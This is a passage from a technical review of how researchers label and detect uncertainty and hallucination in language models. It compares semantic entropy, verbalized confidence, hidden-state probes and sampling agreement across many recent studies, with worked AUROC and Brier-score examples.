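From the middle layers onward, the directions they found with TriviaQA, NQ-Open and PopQA were very similar. The researchers then steered the models by adding a multiple of $\mathbf{r}$ to the hidden states as they generated answers. Adding $\mathbf{r}$ made the answers more hedged, and subtracting it made them more assertive. The direction from TriviaQA had the same effect on the other two datasets. Steering provides stronger evidence than a probe's accuracy because it shows that the direction influences what the model writes.

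They also steered models to hedge when semantic entropy was high and expressed doubt was low. On NQ-Open, Llama-3.1-8B's confident false answers fell from 40.2% to 26.2%, while its correct answers fell only from 50.7% to 47.7%. Random vectors of similar size lowered confident false answers to 35.2%, so about a third of the improvement did not depend on the steering vector's direction. Refusals also rose from 9% to 20%.

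Before steering, expressed doubt often correlated only weakly with semantic entropy. For Llama-3.1-8B, the correlation was 0.59 on TriviaQA, 0.38 on NQ-Open and 0.05 on PopQA. Refusals can't be the only cause of the low correlations, because Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-70B refused similar shares of PopQA questions (15% and 14%) but had correlations of 0.15 and 0.59.

The researchers then tested how well each signal, and a logistic regression on both, detected false answers. The AUROCs were:

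| Model | Dataset | Semantic entropy | Expressed doubt | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | TriviaQA | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | NQ-Open | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | PopQA | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| Mistral-7B | TriviaQA | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Mistral-7B | NQ-Open | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Mistral-7B | PopQA | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | TriviaQA | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
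| Qwen2.5-7B | NQ-Open | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | PopQA | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.75 |

Semantic entropy did better than expressed doubt on every dataset for Llama, but worse on every dataset for Qwen. Testing only one of these models would have led to a clear but misleading conclusion about which label to prefer.

Ji and colleagues counted refusals as non-hallucinated, along with correct answers, which complicates the comparison. Qwen refused 37% of PopQA questions and answered 18% correctly, so about two thirds of its non-hallucinated cases were refusals, which express doubt almost by definition. The 0.76 that expressed doubt scored on Qwen may therefore come in large part from separating refusals from answers. But Llama refused even more of the same questions (43%), and expressed doubt scored only 0.62 there.

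### Easier to predict than accuracy

In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) compared probes for stated confidence with probes for empirical accuracy. They prompted the model to solve a problem, to state its confidence that it could solve it, or, in a joint prompt, to do both. To measure empirical accuracy, they had the model answer each question 50 times.

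On new questions put to Qwen2.5-7B, the probes predicted stated confidence with an $R^2$ of 0.85 and empirical accuracy with an $R^2$ of 0.55, where $R^2$ is the share of the variation in a label that the predictions account for. Stated confidence was easier to predict, even though it is a weaker indicator of whether the model is right. Someone who picked the training target that a probe fits best would pick the wrong one for catching errors.

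The difference is less surprising given where in the prompts the probes are applied. The confidence prompt ends with "Confidence:", and the hidden state comes from the last token, just before the model writes its number. In the late layers, a probe there has access to nearly the same information as the model's output. The solving prompt ends before the model has started a worked solution, so the accuracy probe must predict how 50 attempts will turn out.

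Stated confidence is also easy to change. Miao and Ungar built a steering vector from questions where different instructions had led a model to state high or low confidence. Applied to Llama-3.1-8B on MATH, the vector could lower average stated confidence from 45% to 18% or raise it to 86%. The model only rated its confidence in these runs, so the change did not involve its ability to solve the problems.

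Miao and Ungar chose the steering strength for each question so that the model's stated confidence matched the accuracy probe's prediction. This cut expected calibration error on MATH from 14.9% to 3.7% for Llama and from 35.1% to 3.3% for Mistral. The improvement is useful to someone who reads the stated confidence, but it comes from the accuracy labels, because the steered model reports the score of a probe trained on correctness.

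### Does the model encode the two separately?

Miao and Ungar conclude that a model has accuracy information it fails to use when it states its confidence, because it encodes the two in separate directions. Their main evidence is the cosine similarity between the two probes' weight vectors:

$$\cos(\mathbf{w}_1,\mathbf{w}_2)=\frac{\mathbf{w}_1^\top\mathbf{w}_2}{\lVert\mathbf{w}_1\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{w}_2\rVert}.$$

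The cosine similarity is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. For Qwen2.5-7B, it stayed below 0.04 at every layer.

That number is weak evidence by itself. Almost any two vectors with thousands of dimensions are nearly at right angles. For random vectors of dimension $d$, the cosine has a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{d}$. A Qwen2.5-7B hidden state has 3,584 dimensions, so the standard deviation is about 0.017, and 95% of random pairs fall within 0.033 of zero. The measured cosine shows that the probes' weights are about as dissimilar as two unrelated vectors, but not that the model keeps two separate records.

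Directions for a single label can also be nearly orthogonal. *Correctness Is a Direction* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) computed directions that separate right answers from wrong ones on three benchmarks. In two small models, the cosines between these directions were below 0.15 in absolute value. Armstrong and colleagues infer that models encode several kinds of correctness. If so, a low cosine between a confidence probe and one accuracy probe doesn't show how confidence relates to the other kinds. Otherwise, low cosines are weaker evidence of separate encoding than both papers assume.

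Two probes can have orthogonal weight vectors and still produce highly correlated scores. Suppose two numbers in the hidden state have a correlation of 0.9, and one probe uses only the first while another uses only the second. Their weight vectors have a cosine of zero, but their scores have a correlation of 0.9. Miao and Ungar fitted one of their probes to hidden states from the solving prompt and the other to those from the confidence prompt, so some of the difference between the weights may also come from the prompts.

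Miao and Ungar also report a measure that gives a different result. They took the difference between the average hidden states of high- and low-confidence cases, did the same for high and low accuracy, and computed the cosine between the two directions. The cosine reached +0.26 with the confidence-only prompt, more than ten times the random standard deviation, and −0.63 with the joint prompt. By this measure, the directions are not orthogonal in either setting, but somewhat aligned in the first and strongly opposed in the second.

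Miao and Ungar attribute the reversal to reasoning, which they think disrupts the model's self-assessment. This is doubtful because their joint prompt asks for the confidence rating before the solution, and the hidden states come from the end of the prompt, before the model has written any reasoning. The instruction to do both tasks may be enough to change the directions. The model might also state higher confidence on problems it tends to get wrong, in which case the two differences would point in opposite directions regardless of how it encoded the information.

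Miao and Ungar give better evidence in their appendix. They used matched hidden states for both labels, which removes the difference in prompts, and found ten useful directions for each label instead of one. The average angle between the two sets was 76 to 80 degrees, compared with about 79 for random sets. They then deleted one set of directions from the hidden states and retrained the probes. The confidence probe kept 96 to 99% of its original $R^2$ without the accuracy directions, and the accuracy probe kept 72 to 96% without the confidence directions. Deleting a label's own directions reduced its $R^2$ to about zero.

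This supports the modest claim that most of the accuracy information a linear probe can find is outside the directions that best predict stated confidence. But the loss of up to 28% at some layers is not negligible. The part of $R^2$ unique to accuracy was also only 0.17 to 0.28, well below the headline 0.55, so there was less accuracy information to divide. And if a model's stated confidence is a poor guide to its accuracy, probes for the two will have little in common whatever happens inside the model, so the geometry partly reflects the poor calibration it is supposed to explain.

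### An assessment made just after the answer

Kumaran and colleagues found evidence, mainly in Gemma 3 27B, that stated confidence reflects a real assessment of the answer, although the preceding results could suggest it is only a way of speaking. Their prompt showed a trivia question, the model's earlier answer, a line break, and then a request for a confidence rating. A token's hidden state can draw only on earlier tokens, so the hidden state at the line break cannot reflect the request. If that state already determines the rating, the model must have assessed the answer before it processed the request.

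To test this, the researchers took the hidden state at the line break from a question with a low confidence rating and inserted it into a run with a high one. The text of the question and answer stayed the same, but the stated confidence fell. The reverse swap raised it, and both effects were larger than those of swaps between questions with similar ratings. The same swap one token later had no such effect. In another experiment, the researchers prevented the token just before the rating from drawing directly on the question and answer. The rating changed in only about 10% of cases, no more than in a control, so the model was not computing its confidence from scratch when asked.

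They also tested whether stated confidence merely reflects the probabilities the model assigned to the words of its answer. Six summaries of the answer's token probabilities together explained 10% of the variance in stated confidence, and the hidden state at the line break explained a further 38%. Steering the model just before it began its answer had no effect on stated confidence, which also suggests that the confidence assessment uses more than the signals that produced the answer.

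Stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of about 0.71, compared with 0.75 for the average log-probability of the answer's tokens. The model apparently evaluates its answer using more than token probabilities, but the extra information did not make its rating more accurate.

These findings are compatible with those of Miao and Ungar, who asked for confidence before the model answered. Confidence stated at that point is a forecast, whereas confidence stated afterward can take the answer's content into account. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) collects both kinds and trains separate probes on the hidden states before and after the solution. A dataset of stated confidence should record which kind it contains, because the same model may give different numbers for the two.

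### Knowing without saying

In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) studied what happens when a model works from a mistake it did not make. They generated 500 arithmetic problems with two to four steps and replaced an intermediate answer with a wrong one, for example by adding 1 or multiplying by 10. They then trained probes on hidden states to distinguish the altered contexts from the clean ones.

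The probes did this with an AUROC above 0.98 for all five model variants, each with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They also reached at least 0.91 on types of error absent from their training data, so they had learned more than a list of specific mistakes. The models' wording gave almost no sign of the problem. The four variants without extended reasoning produced 258 outputs each and never hedged. When asked for a confidence score, the models mostly gave values near the two ends of the scale, and error rates were similar at both ends.

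The probes' label was whether the researchers had inserted an error, which is neither uncertainty nor correctness, so the result doesn't show that the models knew they were wrong and didn't say so. When Goel and colleagues used the same probes to predict whether an inserted error would turn a right final answer into a wrong one, the AUROC was between 0.47 and 0.53, close to chance. Replacing the corrupted step often stopped the probes from firing without a matching gain in accuracy.

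The near-chance result is limited because relatively few cases could count as failures. The failure label applies only where the model had solved the clean version of a problem. The four variants without extended reasoning solved only 23 to 31% of the clean problems, and the one with it solved 13%. Even so, the study shows how someone who did not check what the label recorded could mistake near-perfect detection of a bad input for near-perfect detection of uncertainty.

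### When sampling agreement judges the statement

Correctness is the usual standard for stated confidence, but some researchers prefer a different one. Under faithful calibration, a model should sound as confident as its repeated answers are consistent. Liu and colleagues split a response into $N$ claims, have a model rate how decisively each claim $A_n$ is worded, and compute

$$F=1-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\bigl|\mathrm{dec}(A_n)-\mathrm{conf}(A_n)\bigr|.$$

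The confidence term is roughly the share of 20 further samples that support the claim. Verbalized confidence, one candidate label for uncertainty, is therefore judged against another candidate, sampling agreement.

In the Australia example, eight of ten samples support "Sydney". If the model's wording conveys 95% confidence, its score is 1 − |0.95 − 0.8|, or 0.85. If the wording conveys 5%, which would serve the reader much better, the score is 0.25.

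Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) defend this standard in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*. They doubt that models have enough information to separate all their true answers from their false ones. In their simulation, a detector with an AUROC of 0.71 had to discard 52% of the correct answers to reduce the error rate from 25% to 5%. They consider consistency a more achievable target because it is a fact about the model. On their account, "I am confident" means that the model would probably give the same answer again. They call a consistent false answer an "honest mistake", which only more knowledge can fix.

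They consider the objection that hidden states do contain the truth and that researchers only need better probes. They reply that this would require a representation of truth that works for the whole range of obscure facts, and they cite probes that fail on new kinds of data. That is a fair reason to pursue consistency as well, but a reader will still take "I'm 95% sure it's Sydney" to mean there is a 95% chance that the answer is Sydney. The listener-based definition of hedging relies on that interpretation, so the formula compares a perceived probability of truth with a rate of repetition.

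The criterion also depends on the sampling settings used to produce its label. As described earlier, a lower sampling temperature can raise Sydney's share from 80% to 88%. The score for the same 95% statement would then rise from 0.85 to 0.93, with no change to the model or its wording. Because the formula uses an absolute difference, a low score can't show whether the stated confidence or the agreement between samples is the worse measure of uncertainty.

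Liu and colleagues tested 16 models on ten datasets and averaged $F$ so that every level of consistency counted equally. Without special instructions, the models' averages were between 0.36 and 0.54. This is close to what constant assertiveness would produce. If the wording always conveys full confidence, $F$ equals the consistency $v$, and its average is

$$\int_0^1 v\,dv=0.5.$$

The averages rose to between 0.50 and 0.62 with the best of several simple prompts for each dataset. By the same formula, a model that always sounded half sure would score 0.75, although its wording would give no information about any particular answer. Faithfulness scores, like expected calibration error, therefore need to be accompanied by a measure of ranking. Liu and colleagues report one, the rank correlation between average decisiveness and average consistency across datasets, which was between −0.22 and 0.23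 for 14 of the 16 models.

A model might still use hedges consistently in its own way, even if people would interpret them differently. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this with 13 models and 11 datasets. For each hedge, such as "I think", they averaged the sampling consistency of the sentences in which a model used it, then used that average to predict the consistency of new sentences with the same hedge. The average error was 0.08 to 0.16 within a dataset and 0.12 to 0.29 on a different one.

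The averages for different hedges were also close together, so the choice of hedge was often a poor indicator of consistency. Most models ranked the hedges in a similar order across datasets, but much of that similarity came from sentences with no hedge. When Liu and Cohan excluded those sentences, the rank correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini-2.5-Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B. To turn hedges into labels based on a model's own usage, a researcher would need a separate conversion for each dataset, and many of the resulting labels would be nearly the same.

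## Where the labels disagree on the same questions

Models tend to answer more consistently when they are right, so the labels agree on most questions. The remaining questions can still decide which detector looks better. In an invented example, a model answers each of 100 questions ten times, and a researcher records whether the answers were consistent and whether the most common one was right:

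| | Right | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | 50 | 15 | 65 |
| Inconsistent | 10 | 25 | 35 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

Suppose one yes-or-no detector flags exactly the 35 inconsistent questions and another flags exactly the 40 wrong answers. Each has an AUROC of 1.0 on the label it matches.

The inconsistency detector's AUROC for errors compares each of the 40 wrong answers with each of the 60 right ones, for 2,400 pairs. The detector flags only the wrong answer in 25 × 50 = 1,250 pairs and only the right answer in 15 × 10 = 150. In the other 1,000, it flags both or neither, and each of these ties counts as half. The AUROC is therefore (1,250 + 500)/2,400, or 0.73.

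When inconsistency is the label, there are 35 × 65 = 2,275 pairs. The error detector again orders 1,250 correctly and 150 incorrectly, and the other 875 are ties. Each tie counts as half a correct pair, so the detector's AUROC is (1,250 + 437.5)/2,275, or 0.74.

| Detector | Scored on inconsistency | Scored on error |
|---|---|---|
| Flags every inconsistent question | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| Flags every wrong answer | 0.74 | 1.00 |

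A researcher who reported only one column would name a clear winner, but the other column reverses the result. The reversal comes entirely from the choice of label, so adding more questions in the same proportions would not remove it. Even a mediocre accuracy probe, with an AUROC of 0.80 on errors, would beat the perfect inconsistency detector in the right-hand column.

The inconsistency detector's AUROC of 0.73 also averages 0.92 on the 25 inconsistent errors and 0.42 on the 15 consistent ones. The 0.42 is worse than guessing because the detector flags ten right answers and none of the consistent errors.

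Real measurements come close to these figures. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Tan and colleagues, who drew fifteen answers to each question. Semantic entropy's AUROC for detecting errors was 0.46 when all fifteen answers were the same wrong answer and 0.88 when the errors were inconsistent.

Two signals from the same model can also disagree about which wrong answers to flag. *DECK* (Chauhan, 2026) tested Llama-3-8B, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash on four sets of short questions. For each model and question set, Chauhan took the best consistency-based score and the best score based on token probabilities, and set each threshold where it best separated right answers from wrong ones. The two scores disagreed on 21% to 42% of the wrong answers across the twelve combinations.

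### Three signals from five small models

Ghosh and colleagues compared stated confidence, sampling agreement and a probe on five Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, including base and instruction-tuned versions of the largest. Three question sets tested factual recall: the most popular fifth of PopQA, the least popular fifth, and SimpleQA. Three more tested reasoning: school maths problems from GSM8K, easier problems from MATH, and harder problems from MATH. Each of the 30 combinations of model and question set had 500 questions, with 300 for training, 100 for calibration and 100 for testing.

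The researchers preregistered the study, fixing their hypotheses and the rules for passing them before they saw the results. Without this step, a researcher with several labels available could pick the one on which a favored signal does best. Of the five hypotheses, two failed, one got no support and one got partial support. The fifth, a comparison of the base and tuned models, could not be tested because the base model almost always used just two of the five confidence labels offered.

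The probe was trained to predict whether the semantic entropy of ten sampled answers was above the median for that model and question set. It read the last token of the prompt, before the model began answering. It became informative about 7% of the way through the layers on recall questions and 28% of the way through on reasoning questions, although on recall a classifier given only the question's words usually did as well. The preregistered test of the difference in depth between recall and reasoning, which used five depths, was marginal. A finer test at 21 depths gave clearer support, but the researchers designed it after seeing the first result, and much of the difference came from GSM8K.

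Across all the test questions, stated confidence and the probe's score had a rank correlation of only 0.086. The main text reports this figure for stated confidence against both other signals, but the appendix reports it only for the probe. The probe and the sampled answers agreed moderately in most combinations, but some of that agreement comes from training the probe on how much the sampled answers varied.

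The correlation of 0.086 rises to 0.83 if each signal is first calibrated within each combination of model and question set. Calibration pulls every signal toward the accuracy of its combination, which makes all the signals high on easy sets and low on hard ones. Ghosh and colleagues attribute most of the 0.83 to these differences in difficulty, so the higher correlation does not show that the signals agree about individual questions.

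Averaging had a similar effect in an earlier study. In *Are Large Language Models More Honest in Their Probabilistic or Verbalized Confidence?*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2024) had four models add "certain" or "uncertain" to each answer and compared the word with the average log-probability of the answer's tokens. Over individual questions, the rank correlations were between 0.13 and 0.38. When they sorted the questions from Natural Questions into ten groups by token probability and compared the group averages, the correlations rose to between 0.75 and 0.95. The two signals tend to rise together across groups of questions but often disagree about a particular answer.

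Stated confidence and token probability also lead to opposite kinds of mistake. Llama 2 said "certain" and was wrong on 53% of the questions. A threshold on token probability cut this share to 5%, but it marked 22% of the questions as uncertain when the answer was right, compared with 2% for stated confidence. Overall, the threshold matched correctness on 73% of the questions and stated confidence on 45%. But Llama 2 got only 30% of the questions right, so marking every answer as uncertain would have matched on 70%.

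Stated confidence may track token probabilities more closely in more capable models. In *Confidence Under the Hood*, Kumar, Morabito and colleagues (2024) found an average rank correlation between the two of about 0.4 for GPT-4 on five multiple-choice datasets. The correlation was close to zero for the original GPT-3 and ranged from −0.14 to 0.15 for two open models with 2.7 and 7 billion parameters.

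### One model, three ways of asking

Ghosh and colleagues also used three formats to ask the model for its stated confidence. In format A, the model gave a whole number from 0 to 100. In format B, it chose one of five labels, from "certain" to "no idea". In format C, it could answer or pass, with one point for a right answer, minus two for a wrong one and zero for passing.

If all three formats measured one underlying confidence, they should rank the questions in a similar order. The researchers had required a rank correlation of at least 0.60 between each pair, but the results fell far short:

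| Formats | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Number and label | 0.126 |
| Number and answer-or-pass | −0.069 |
| Label and answer-or-pass | 0.247 |

Of 15,000 responses in the number format, 13,121 stated a confidence of 90 or more. Scores that vary so little can't rank questions well, which limits their correlation with other labels. The answer-or-pass format also limits the correlation because it has only two values.

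But the responses conflict even without a correlation. With a probability $p$ of being right, answering earns $p-2(1-p)=3p-2$ points on average, so answering is better than passing whenever $p$ is above two thirds. A model that is at least 90% confident should therefore never pass, but the Qwen models passed on 26.8% of the questions for which they had stated a confidence of 90 or more.

"Verbalized confidence" therefore covers more than one label. A probe trained on the numbers from format A would learn to predict something almost unrelated to the choices in format C, even though the same model gave both in response to the same questions.

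### Calibration and resolution

On the 842 test questions that had all three signals, as noted earlier, stated confidence was better calibrated than sampling agreement but had half the resolution. The Brier score takes both into account. It is the average squared difference between a predicted probability $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split it into three parts. Put the predictions into groups, where group $k$ has $n_k$ predictions of $p_k$ and an accuracy of $\bar y_k$, and let $\bar y$ be the overall accuracy. Then

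$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i (p_i-y_i)^2=\underbrace{\sum_k\frac{n_k}{N}(p_k-\bar y_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}}-\underbrace{\sum_k\frac{n_k}{N}(\bar y_k-\bar y)^2}_{\text{resolution}}+\underbrace{\bar y(1-\bar y)}_{\text{uncertainty}}.$$

Reliability measures calibration error and should be low. Resolution measures how much accuracy differs between groups and should be high. The last term depends only on how often the model is right, so it is the same for every signal.

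The 100 questions from the opening table show how one forecaster can have better calibration but worse resolution than another. The first gives every answer a 60% chance of being right, which is the overall accuracy. The second gives 90% on the consistent questions and 20% on the inconsistent ones, where the true accuracies are 77% and 29%.

| Forecaster | ECE | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
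|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 60% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.240 | 0.240 |
| 90% or 20% by consistency | 0.115 | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.240 | 0.201 |

The constant forecast is perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing which answers to check. The other forecast gives probabilities that are too extreme in both directions, but it identifies most of the errors and has the better Brier score.

Ghosh and colleagues found a milder version of this contrast. Their values on the 842 questions were:

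| Signal | ECE | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.037 | 0.0017 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Probe | 0.050 | 0.0022 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Sampling agreement | 0.070 | 0.0081 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

With 28% of the answers right, the uncertainty term is 0.28 × 0.72, or about 0.20. This is also the maximum resolution, which a signal reaches only if it separates every right answer from every wrong one. Stated confidence reached about 16% of that maximum, the probe 25% and sampling agreement 31%. The probe did well given that its training labels contained no information about correctness and that it needs no sampling once trained.

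The researchers looked for cases where stated confidence and sampling agreement fell on opposite sides of 0.5. In their original run, they counted 90 cases of low stated confidence with high agreement and only nine of the reverse, which misleadingly suggests that the models were heavily underconfident. They attribute most of this imbalance to the cutoff, since calibrated stated confidence never rose above 0.5 in nine of the ten combinations that supplied these questions. The average difference between the two signals was close to zero.

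Even when the label is always correctness, the choice of metric can change which signal does best. Ding compared three signals from GPT-4.1 mini on 50 hard science questions. Sampling agreement had the highest rank correlation with correctness, 0.31 against 0.21 for stated confidence. But stated confidence did better on a measure of how error rates change as the model answers more of the questions. With only 50 questions, all the differences were within the margin of error.

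### Certain, wrong and able to answer correctly

A model may make a consistent error because it has learned something false. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) looked instead for wrong answers that a model gives with high certainty even though it can give the right one. It tested Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B on TriviaQA and Natural Questions.

To measure knowledge, they put each question to the model after three worked examples and collected six answers, one by greedy decoding and five sampled at a temperature of 0.5. They counted the model as knowing the answer if all six matched the reference exactly, so "knowledge" here means perfect measured accuracy with one particular prompt. The model met this standard on about two thirds of the TriviaQA questions and just under a third of those from Natural Questions.

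They then asked the known questions again with other prompts, some of which were ordinary requests for help while others explicitly asked for accuracy. Llama first named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, then switched to the Arctic fox when the prompt asked for truthful answers. With the most realistic prompts, the models got 4% to 5% of the known questions wrong on TriviaQA and 7% to 11% on Natural Questions. The new prompts contained one worked example instead of three, which may explain some of the changes.

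The researchers measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the answer's first token, the gap between the two most probable first tokens, and semantic entropy. They set each threshold to minimize the total number of certain wrong answers and uncertain right ones, using equal numbers of right and wrong answers. This makes certain errors harder to find, so the result is more convincing.

Of the errors on known questions, between 9% and 43% still counted as certain. For Mistral, certain errors made up just under 1% of all known questions in TriviaQA and about 4% in Natural Questions, by a rough calculation from the first-token results.

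On Natural Questions, 40% of Mistral's errors counted as certain by first-token probability and 42% by the gap between tokens, but only 20% by semantic entropy. So about half of the errors that seem certain from the next-token distribution would lose that label if the researcher sampled full answers and compared their meanings.

Simhi and colleagues checked their division between known and unknown facts by steering the models toward truthful answers. Steering can't supply a fact that the model lacks. It corrected 13% to 21% of the errors on known facts and 5% to 7% of the others, so the division reflects a real difference. The errors on known facts therefore differ from the association-driven ones described earlier, where the model may never have learned the right fact.

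Their argument that high-certainty errors form a distinct group is weaker. These errors overlapped more across prompts than random samples of errors did. On Natural Questions, with first-token probability as the measure of certainty, the overlap was 26% to 41% for high-certainty errors and 5% to 14% for random ones. But the same would happen if certainty were simply a stable property of each question. The experiment would need to compare high-certainty errors with, for example, the least certain errors, which might overlap just as much.

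In the detection tests, methods based on certainty did well on average but poorly on errors the model made with certainty. Logistic regression on hidden states, trained to separate wrong answers from right ones, had a much smaller drop in performance on these errors. It improved slightly more when they made up 65% of the wrong answers in its training data.

*HACK* extends *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025), which found that 10% to 40% of errors on known questions were above the certainty threshold. The earlier study used two rather artificial prompts, one in a child's voice and one about two students, with deliberate spelling mistakes. *HACK* added more natural prompts and got a similar range, so the odd wording probably didn't cause the high-certainty errors.

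### Separate features for uncertainty and error

If a model can be uncertain and right, or certain and wrong, uncertainty and error may correspond to different parts of its hidden states. *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?* (Patel, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a hidden state as a combination of a few active features chosen from many thousands.

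They used 14,042 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a benchmark covering many school and university subjects, half to find features and half to test them. For uncertainty they introduced a further definition, the entropy of the model's probabilities for the four answer options:

$$H=-\sum_{i=1}^{4}p_i\ln p_i .$$

The entropy of a model's probabilities over four answer options ranges from 0 to ln 4 (1.39 nats) and requires no sampling. If the model answers with a single letter, this is roughly the value that semantic entropy would approach with many samples at temperature 1. It can't be applied directly to open questions, which have no list of options.

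The researchers labeled the quarter of questions with the lowest entropy "confident" and the quarter with the highest entropy "uncertain", and dropped the rest. They counted a feature as an uncertainty feature if it was more active on uncertain right answers than on confident right answers, and as an incorrectness feature if it was more active on confident wrong answers than on confident right answers. They called features that met both conditions "confounded".

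| Features | Found in Llama-3.1-8B | Found in Gemma-2-9B | Same category under a median split (Llama, Gemma) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure uncertainty | 700 | 7,766 | 38.7%, 61.1% |
| Pure incorrectness | 255 | 3,778 | 7.5%, 16.4% |
| Confounded | 102 | 934 | 90.2%, 63.1% |

To find out what the features do, Patel and colleagues set them to zero while the model was answering. Removing a single pure uncertainty feature lowered accuracy by as much as 10.2 percentage points in Llama and 8.7 in Gemma. Removing a single pure incorrectness feature generally had almost no effect. Accuracy barely changed for 68% of the 137 they tested in Llama.

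Removing 55 confounded features together raised Llama's accuracy from 61.9% to 63.0%, or about 77 more correct answers on the 7,021 test questions. Average entropy fell from 0.82 to 0.21 nats. Removing random features chosen by the same screening rules left both almost unchanged. In Gemma, the same procedure raised accuracy by only 0.2 points and roughly halved the entropy.

It seems doubtful that this improves output quality, as Patel and colleagues claim. A model would have an entropy of 0.21 nats if it gave one option a probability of about 96% and split the rest evenly among the others. Llama's accuracy stayed near 63%, so it had probably become badly overconfident.

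The clearest evidence that uncertainty and correctness can change separately comes from a comparison of two rules for selecting features. Patel and colleagues selected 55 features whose individual removal lowered entropy without reducing accuracy, and 86 based on entropy alone. Removing either set cut entropy by about 0.6 nats, so the two interventions would seem equally successful to anyone who measured only entropy. But accuracy rose by 1.1 points when the 55 features were removed and fell by 10.8 points when the 86 were removed.

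The claim that models have pure incorrectness features is much less secure. Only 7.5% of those in Llama kept their category when Patel and colleagues split the questions at the median entropy instead of the two outer quarters. They reply that most of the others became confounded rather than disappearing, and that the inert features came from the stricter split, which should give the cleanest cases. But the category depends heavily on the cutoff if a modest change turns most "pure" features into confounded ones.

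Some of these features may also be statistical accidents. The researchers tested thousands of features and accepted any with a p-value below 0.05, without correcting for the number of tests. Among 10,000 features with no relation to error, about 250 would pass a two-sided test at that level in the required direction by chance. In Llama, classifiers using the pure incorrectness features predicted correctness on the other half of the questions with close to chance accuracy. Removing features that can't predict errors should also have no effect.

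Three confounded features from one layer, by contrast, predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.79. The entropy of the four options did slightly better, at 0.81. The two labels overlapped a good deal on these questions, so a detector could score well on both without distinguishing them.

### Larger models and reasoning models

Most of this evidence comes from small models. The Qwen models in the audit by Ghosh and colleagues had at most 7 billion parameters, and Patel and colleagues used models with 8 and 9 billion. Both studies by Simhi and colleagues also checked the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2, whose errors were about as certain as those of the 9-billion version.

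*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) tested eight larger configurations, including GPT-4o and four reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. Each model answered a question and rated its confidence. In a separate step, it saw its answer again and chose whether to show it to a user or say "I don't know". The ratings came before any mention of this choice.

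Stated confidence predicted the choice better than it predicted correctness. The difference in AUROC averaged 0.16 over 46 combinations of model, dataset, prompt and rating format, and was about as large for reasoning models as for the others. For token probabilities, the average difference was close to zero. Numerical ratings could also fail completely in a larger model, as on one benchmark where more than 98% of Gemma 4 31B's ratings were 100.

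Such a gap could arise even if stated confidence were only a noisy estimate of correctness, because a model that abstains whenever its confidence is low will make choices that match its confidence. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could predict. In the models without reasoning, the remainder still predicted the model's choice (median AUROC 0.64) but not correctness (0.49). Stated confidence seems to partly reflect the model's willingness to stand by an answer, apart from the evidence for it.

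Kumaran also trained two probes that differed only in their labels, using the same questions and the same hidden states of Gemma 4 31B, taken just after the answer. The probe for the later choice reached an AUROC of about 0.94, while the one for correctness reached about 0.66.

The order in which Ghosh and colleagues ranked the signals may not hold for reasoning models. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, tested three such models, with 8 to 30 billion parameters, on 17 tasks. They averaged stated confidence over the samples that gave the most common answer, and compared it with sampling agreement as predictors of correctness:

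| Subject | Stated confidence, 2 samples | Agreement, 2 samples | Stated confidence, 8 samples | Agreement, 8 samples | Both, 2 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Science and engineering | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Humanities | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.75 |

Agreement is at a disadvantage with two samples, because they can only match or differ, which produces many ties. With eight samples the gap was smaller, but stated confidence still did better on average. Agreement did better on a few tasks, including law and a small set of competition problems. An equal mix of both signals with two samples did better than either signal alone with eight, so each must have caught errors the other missed.

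Reasoning may also shift errors toward the kind that agreement between answers can't detect. Althoubi used Qwen3 models of 8 and 32 billion parameters, in which a user can turn reasoning on or off without changing the weights. Both models answered every problem eight times in each mode. With reasoning on, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to be identical in all ten combinations of model size and dataset. On a set of competition maths problems, the chance rose from 0.38 to 0.51 for the smaller model.

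When the models reasoned, the share of problems on which they got fewer than half of the answers right also fell, from 37% to 14% on average. To rule out that only the hardest problems were left, Althoubi repeated the comparison on problems that the models got wrong at least twice both with and without reasoning. Wrong answers still matched more often with reasoning in all nine cases with enough problems to test.

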